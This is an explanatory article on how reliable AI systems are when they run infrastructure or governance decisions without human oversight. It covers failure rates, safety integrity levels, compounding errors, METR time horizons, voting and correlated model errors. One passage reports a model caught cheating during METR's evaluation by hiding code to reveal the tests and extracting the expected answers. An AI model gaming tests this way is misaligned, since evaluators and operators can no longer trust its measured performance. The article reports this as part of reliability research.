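# How reliable AI systems are when they run infrastructure or make governance decisions for long periods without human oversight

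## What reliable unsupervised operation means

A system operates unsupervised when no person approves or watches its individual decisions as it makes them. Lifts, thermostats and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants have worked this way for decades. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) can do the same for weeks, months or years in larger jobs, such as balancing a power grid or deciding who receives a public benefit. To answer it, people have to measure how often these systems fail and how badly, and, because every machine fails eventually, decide how rare failure must be. Safety engineers have long worked on both problems, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

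### Reliability, failure rate and availability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A reliability figure means little without the conditions and the time, because a system that is 99% reliable over a year fails far less often than one that is 99% reliable over a day. The failure rate, usually written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, or per decision if the work consists of separate decisions. If the rate stays constant, the mean time between failures (the average running time between one failure and the next) is 1/λ, and the reliability over t hours is e^(−λt). Availability is the share of time the system is in working order, which equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean repair time.

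A pumping station controller that fails on average once every 1,000 hours of running and takes 10 hours to repair has a failure rate of 0.001 per hour and an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99%. Its reliability over a 30-day month of 720 hours is e^(−0.72), about 49%, so a controller that works 99% of the time is slightly more likely than not to fail within the month. The availability figure assumes that somebody notices the fault at once. If the station is unattended and repair starts a week after the fault, availability drops to about 85%, even though the failure rate is the same.

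Engineers count dangerous failures separately because not every failure does harm. A shutdown system that fails to trip as pressure rises can kill people, while a false trip stops production. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety system will work properly when needed, under stated conditions and within a stated period.

### Rule-based automation, learned controllers and agents

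Rule-based automation is software that follows rules written by people rather than learned from data. In a chemical plant, it includes trips, which return a process to a safe state when it leaves its safe limits, and interlocks, which block control actions that might cause an accident. In government, it includes programs that calculate pensions from a formula. Such software fails when a rule is wrong or when a case arises that the rule's writers did not foresee, but an engineer or a lawyer can read the rule and find the mistake.

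A learned controller is a system trained to set the controls of a physical process, such as cooling or power flow, usually within fixed limits. Its output may be only a few numbers, such as a valve position or a target temperature, but nobody can tell what it will do in a given state by reading it, as they could with a written rule. People can, however, confine it to an operating envelope, the range of conditions and actions it is designed for and allowed to work within. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), accordingly treats AI inside a safety function separately from AI that runs equipment protected by a conventional safety function.

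Here, an agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last. The tools may be database queries, payments or the control software of a plant. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the classical definition of reliability fits agents badly. The definition assumes agreement on what counts as a failure, but an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It also assumes a known pattern of demands, which is unrealistic when an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software and the users change. The paper instead measures whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it withstands faults and reworded instructions, whether its confidence matches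 its success, and how much harm its errors do.

One installation can combine an agent that draws up the schedule, a learned controller that adjusts the flow and a rule-based trip that backs up both. Even if the trip has worked well for years, its record is not evidence of how reliable the agent is.

### Degrees of human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can notice, stop or correct what a system does before it causes harm. In the tightest arrangement, a person approves each action. Coding assistants mostly began this way, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this human check for the tools' wide adoption despite imperfect reliability. In a looser arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which helps only if the person has enough time, information and authority to act. In unsupervised operation, nobody watches the system as it acts, though someone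 may read a monthly report or audit a sample of old cases after the decisions have taken effect. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant when a person approves each action but unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. It is less clear how much safety human oversight adds. HSE counts a plant operator who must respond to an alarm as part of the safety system, and typically assumes that the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may lower the assumed failure rate to one in a hundred. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration holds in *System Design and Analysis*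 (2024), its guidance on certifying airliners, that nobody can yet put a probability on crew error. It allows designers to count on the crew's response if the crew can recognise the warning and the workload is not excessive.

### Why infrastructure and governance are hard cases

The conditions that test infrastructure hardest are rare. A grid controller can run for years without facing a storm, an equipment fault and peak demand at the same time, so a clean record over one mild year is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Many errors also cannot be undone. An operator cannot recall contaminated water from the pipes, and repaying a wrongly stopped benefit does not restore the home a family lost while payments were stopped.

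Feedback on errors may come late or never. Aviation engineers use the term "latent failure" for a fault that nobody detects when it occurs and that does its damage in combination with a later fault. In public administration, an error can go unnoticed when a claimant is wrongly refused and does not appeal. The people affected also cannot switch providers, as a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can, because a household has only one water main and a claimant has only one welfare office.

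Li and colleagues grade tasks by how far someone can verify each output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much accountability matters. Reconciling payments is easy on all four criteria. Automated operations score badly on irreversibility and low to middling on verifiability. Setting policy goals is hard for a different reason, because people still dispute the goal against which the output would be verified. Governance therefore lacks an agreed measure of a right decision, which makes it unclear what to count in a failure rate. An auditor can count decisions that broke the law, misread the file or treated identical applicants differently, but has no agreed standard for judging whether a budget struck the right balance between schools and hospitals. Infrastructure also involves some contested goals, since everyone wants the lights to stay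 on but which district loses power first in a shortage is a political choice.

### Numerical yardsticks

The best-known reliability standard comes from airliner certification. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and asks for an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A machine running continuously at that rate would fail about once every 114,000 years. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, at about one in ten million per flight hour for hazardous ones, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for major ones.

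The limit of one in a billion per flight hour dates from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one in ten million for all system faults together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved onerous, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of the limit. The one in a billion thus applies to each failure condition, and the total across all of them may be a hundred times higher.

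Besides meeting this number, a design must not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show they are independent. Three copies of one AI model would presumably count as one component, because they are liable to misread the same input in the same way.

For industrial plant the main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest, and two different measures. One is for a safety function that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency valve. The other is for a function in more frequent or continuous use. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, sets them side by side:

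| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

King shows that mixing the columns can give impossible results. The example is a safety function that breaks once in 25 years on average and that engineers test once a year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the function is out of order about 2% of the time. If the function is needed once every ten years, multiplying that rate by 2% gives one accident in 500 years. If it is needed 100 times a year, the same multiplication gives two accidents a year, which is impossible for a device that breaks once in 25 years. The correct formula for the accident rate of such a simple function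 is λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)), where λ is the number of failures a year, D the number of demands a year and T the interval between tests in years. As demands become more frequent, the accident rate approaches λ.

A learned controller that holds a temperature and an agent that runs a network are both in constant use, so the hourly column applies if their failure can directly cause an accident. For a control system without a safety rating, HSE accepts no claim of a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years.

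Backup copies help less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, analyzes a protection system with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves. At the failure rates it uses, one valve alone would fail about once in 105 demands, and a pair with wholly independent faults about once in 8,200. However, the example assumes that one fault in ten is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for one shared reason, so the pair fails about once in 950 demands. The whole system fails once in 777 demands, or once in 295 after allowing for more shared faults among the sensors and for yearly tests that miss some faults.

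These calculations cover random hardware failures, not design mistakes. For complex systems, which may be impossible to test exhaustively, the FAA relies on disciplined development to find design mistakes. An AI system's bad decision usually resembles a design mistake more than a hardware failure, so it is uncertain how far the numbers apply to AI. Whether anyone can show that a system meets them is a separate question. The standard is still being revised to cover AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition. Draft text from BSI, the British standards body, brings one class of AI software under the standard directly and a second class only with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. One part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026, according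 to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

### Capability, reliability and human judgment

On one view, AI systems will become more reliable as they become more capable. A model that never made mistakes would also be perfectly consistent and could justifiably express full confidence. As an agent becomes more likely to get each step right, it can complete more steps before someone needs to check its work, and that number grows without limit as the chance of error approaches zero. In some support of this view, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models judge their own chances of success better than older ones did, and break fewer rules. If the trend holds, unsupervised operation depends mainly on better models.

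Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability is separate from accuracy, and found that it improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Two agents can each succeed on 60% of tasks, one always on the same tasks and the other on a different selection each time. A manager can route work around the first agent's weaknesses but not the second's. A simple system such as a pressure trip can also be very dependable within a narrow range of conditions. They grant that perfect accuracy would remove the problem, but expect it to stay out of reach because researchers keep devising harder benchmarks. This argument applies less well to a pumping station, whose daily work does not get harder whenever a better model appears. The doubt there is about how the system will perform in rare conditions, which average accuracy predicts poorly.

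Li and colleagues argue that some decisions need people whatever the error rate. A monitor that reads only a system's own records cannot always detect whether the system still pursues its authorised goal, because a run that has departed from the goal can leave the same records as one that has not. An invented reference in a bibliography, for example, looks just like a real one until someone searches the literature. The missing information has to come from outside the system, but a sensor or a database can supply it without a person. Li and colleagues accept this, and also that more capable systems need less frequent checks. They reserve the authority to set and revise the goal for people and their institutions. This is a claim about who may decide, so a lower failure rate does not answer it. In a cooling plant, people have little left to decide once an engineer has fixed the temperature limits,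 whereas in budgeting, setting the goal is much of the decision.

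## How small error rates add up over months of operation

Suppose a system gets each step of a job right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step job without error 90% of the time, a 100-step job 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. Li and colleagues show that even when errors are not independent, pⁿ is a lower bound on the chance of completing the job without error, where p is now the lowest chance of getting any step right given that all earlier steps were right.

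### A controller that decides every five minutes

A learned controller that adjusts a cooling plant every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being right, the controller makes about ten errors a year on average. It has a 97% chance of running for a day without an error, so an engineer who watched it for a day would probably see nothing wrong. That chance falls to 42% over a 30-day month and to about one in 37,000 over a year.

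To have a 99% chance of a year without errors, the controller needs an error rate ε for which (1 − ε)^105,120 = 0.99. For small ε, the left side is approximately e^(−105,120ε), so ε = −ln 0.99 / 105,120, or about one error in 10 million decisions. This is about a thousandth of the error rate at 99.99% accuracy. The controller would make about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ errors an hour, which would fall within SIL 1, the least strict level of IEC 61508, if every wrong decision were dangerous. At 99.99% accuracy per decision, it would make 1.2 × 10⁻³ errors an hour, 120 times the lowest rate that HSE allows anyone to claim for a control system without a safety rating.

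Whether errors are independent affects the chance of a year without any, but not the average of ten a year. Suppose the errors come in runs of ten, each caused by a sensor sticking for 50 minutes. If these runs occur at random, about once a year on average, roughly a third of years will have no errors. In the other years, the controller gives wrong settings for most of an hour, which may do far more harm than ten errors scattered over the seasons.

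### The half-life model of AI agents

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied similar arithmetic to language-model agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in the next minute of the task however far it has come. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

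S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's suggested explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks in a row, and that failing any one of them fails the whole. If so, agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

Task lengths here are the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much faster. The data come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given probability, so the half-life is the 50% time horizon.

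Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145h. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours therefore has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Sixteen hours is a useful example because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organisation's current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. A month of full-time work for one person is about 160 hours, or ten half-lives, so the agent would complete a task of that length about once in 1,000 attempts. To have a 99% chance of completing it, the agent would need a half-life of about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

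The half-life is hard to estimate precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for the half-life of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. By Ord's formula, the model's 99% horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 57 minutes.

### How well the half-life model fits

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), whatever the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and Li and colleagues give its figures from that month as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between the two measured ratios, so this comparison gives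 the model little support but doesn't count against it.

The constant-hazard model fits less well away from the middle of the curve. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was more than 20%. Agents also sometimes fail at tasks where the constant-hazard model predicts almost no failures. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that Grok 4, an earlier AI model, had failed at tasks of two seconds and two minutes as well as two hours.

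Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), a standard tool for studying lifetimes. When κ is 1 the hazard is constant, and when κ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model tested, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to drop the constant hazard in February 2026. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, a lower κ with the same half-life means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The month of work that defeats a constant-hazard agent 999 times in 1,000 becomes feasible about 6% of the time at κ = 0.6. The horizons at high success rates, however, shrink sharply:

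| Required success rate | Horizon with constant hazard (κ = 1) | Horizon with falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

METR's S-shaped curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times as long under METR's curve as under the Weibull. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates, and METR's suite has somewhat over a hundred.

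Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so Hamilton's inference from the falling hazard that agents overcome problems as they work does not follow. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a high constant hazard and half have a low one. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so the overall curve flattens as if the hazard were falling, although no single attempt becomes safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like those fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

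Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard within each task is constant. If it is, two runs should both succeed exactly as often as one run of a task twice as long. Zhao found that in METR's original data, the five leading models succeeded on both runs more often than that. This would happen if the hazard rose during a task, or if human time poorly predicted how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao's data cannot separate these explanations, and in METR's newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that human time predicts difficulty for AI models well across METR's software tasks, though they suggest interpreting jumps in time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes differently from jumps elsewhere on the scale.

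Many of an AI agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian's analysis found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. An operator cannot rely on a second attempt to fix such failures, because the agent will probably fail again whenever the same situation returns.

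It is also doubtful whether running a pumping station counts as one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of infrastructure control is similarly a long series of short decisions, each based on fresh readings. The relevant figure is then the error rate on short tasks, which had to be about one in 10 million for the five-minute controller. The fitted curves differ most in their estimates of this rate.

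### Recovery between steps

An error does no harm if something corrects it in time. If a system repairs a share r of its errors before they matter, its rate of harmful errors falls from ε to ε(1 − r). The controller with a 99.99% success rate would have a 99% chance of a year without a harmful error if it repaired 99.9% of its mistakes. That repair rate may be realistic for a cooling plant, since a building warms slowly and the next temperature reading arrives five minutes later, but a controller that wrongly disconnects a hospital has no comparable time to correct its mistake.

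Li and colleagues consider a job of 100 steps with a 95% success rate at each. Without correction, the guaranteed minimum chance of getting every step right is only 0.6%. They then add a check after every 13 steps, the longest stretch with at least an even chance of containing no errors, and assume that each check repairs a faulty state 99% of the time. The risk that any of the eight checks leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%.

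A single check at the end would lower the calculated risk further, to about 1%, because the model assumes that a check can repair many errors as easily as one. That is reasonable for a draft document, which nobody uses before the final review, but a valve error can flood a street before a final check takes place. Checks therefore have to come before irreversible actions. The value of p may also fall below 95% during operation, because an agent's earlier errors can make later ones more likely.

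### Voting on each step

Another way to correct errors is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models given the whole puzzle at once had failed beyond about six disks.

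The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the overall strategy and, from earlier steps, only the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), which isolates steps in the same way on this puzzle and on a checkers puzzle, explains that discarding the history prevents errors from building up in the text a model reads.

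For each move the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on one alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of a perfect solution is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. At one error in 1,000 calls, roughly the rate that the researchers measured for short responses, a run without voting would be expected to contain about 1,000 errors. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate a task a thousand times longer needs about one more vote of margin. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

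The errors were partly correlated. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs never made an error on the same step. Over the full million steps, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would happen by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The system removed many of these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

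Several features of the puzzle made the method work. The plan was known in advance, each step was small, and the right answer was the most common one. A program could count the votes by checking which answers matched exactly. The researchers could also measure p beforehand, because they knew the right move at every step. Giving each call a longer stretch of the puzzle would have raised the cost exponentially, since long answers rarely match in full.

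Meyerson and colleagues mention tax returns and social benefits as large processes that such systems might one day run. Parts of that work break down into small steps with one right answer, such as adding up a claimant's income or applying a threshold. Deciding whether two people living at one address are a couple is harder to split up, and to measure the error rate, an agency would need cases whose right answers it already knew. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems cannot be divided this way, and warn that even one step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole task fail.

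### Common-cause failure

How much voting helps the five-minute controller depends on how often the same error appears in every vote. If each vote is correct 99.99% of the time and a decision needs a lead of two votes, independent errors would produce a wrong decision about once in 1,000 years. If one error in ten appears in every vote, a wrong decision gets through about once a year. For a 99% chance of a year without a wrong decision, fewer than one error in a thousand could be shared by all the votes.

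Engineers met this problem with conventional software. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed that separate teams each write a version of a critical program and that the versions vote on the output. They assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested version.

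In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred across the two universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

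The students were less experienced than professional programmers, though the most experienced student's program shared several faults with others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But the million test inputs were all unusual events, and if such an event occurs every ten minutes, the test represents about 20 years of use.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Twenty-seven of these never failed in a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Within each language, the excess was much larger, and shared failures ranged from about 17 times the expected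 number in Python to 155 times in Pascal. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible trio of programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the failures that were peculiar to the worst program. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million tests. Whenever two programs in a trio shared the mistake about circles, they outvoted the third.

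Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern persists, better models will make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common. Shared errors also weaken the case for using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would have made too.

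Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote among models can be right on a question that all of them get wrong. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That is a small number of problems, and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that voting among 17 models that answer questions about images raised accuracy by only 0.41 percentage points over the best single model, partly because wrong answers shared by models of the same family outvoted correct ones.

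*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate on legal questions than the best model alone (84.3% versus 90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Shared errors can also weaken the protection people get from having more than one decision-maker. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. A benefits office could face a similar problem if it used one model to make decisions and a different model to review appeals.

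## Benchmark tests of planning, task length and consistency

Calculating how errors add up requires a success rate. For AI agents, most published success rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. The most often quoted results are METR's time horizons. Other benchmarks measure whether an agent repeats its successes, whether it can draw up a valid plan, and whether it can deliver a whole job that a client would accept.

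### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. The people it hires are also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced member of staff may do much more in that time.

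Each agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β), is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR finds the 80% horizon the same way. If each doubling of length halves the odds of success, an agent with even odds at 16 hours has odds of 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 4 hours.

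METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. On it, METR found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the previous suite of 170 tasks. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, though neither model had changed.

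Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on this suite. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March considered this much too low. The last model on the chart is Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. It has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated it from a general index of model capability.

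METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day as Mythos Preview. To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, but its *February 2026 progress report* had already described the task suite as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

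Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Operators would have a similar problem if they judged an agent by a meter that it could alter.

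*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

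### Why there is no 99% horizon

An operator who plans to leave an agent alone would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one. METR does not report it because measuring it would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them. A few broken tasks could also change the result, since at a 99% success rate a faulty scoring program may cause as many recorded failures as the agent does. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. That is plausible, but the current 99% horizon would still be uncertain, because estimates from different curves fitted to METR's data differ twentyfold.

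There is also some doubt about the scale itself, because METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) drops that assumption and estimates how difficulty changes with human time from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the same set of answers.

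Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, the new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did. Most of the improvement was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

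The consequences are greater for tasks longer than any in the suite, which stops at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising along the same line. It might level off after a day, as it does after two minutes, or it might rise more steeply. A forecast that agents will soon complete month-long tasks extrapolates beyond METR's data.

### Success rates inside AI companies

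OpenAI and Google have each published figures on how well AI agents do the work of the company's own researchers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help at OpenAI finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

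Naam calculates from such figures that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because an expert in a particular field may do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave METR's horizons three to four times as long. Naam's figure for OpenAI includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

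One of OpenAI's categories, monitoring the long training runs that produce a new model, is close to infrastructure work. Agents succeeded at it 79% of the time, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. Even in monitoring, a failure rate of about one in five would be far too high for an unattended control room. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

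### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A time horizon averages over attempts and tasks, so it does not show whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed a study to measure this. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

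Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under company rules. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

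To measure consistency, the researchers ran every task five times, with each model's randomness setting at zero where possible. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The researchers also compared the agent's actions and its use of time and money across runs.

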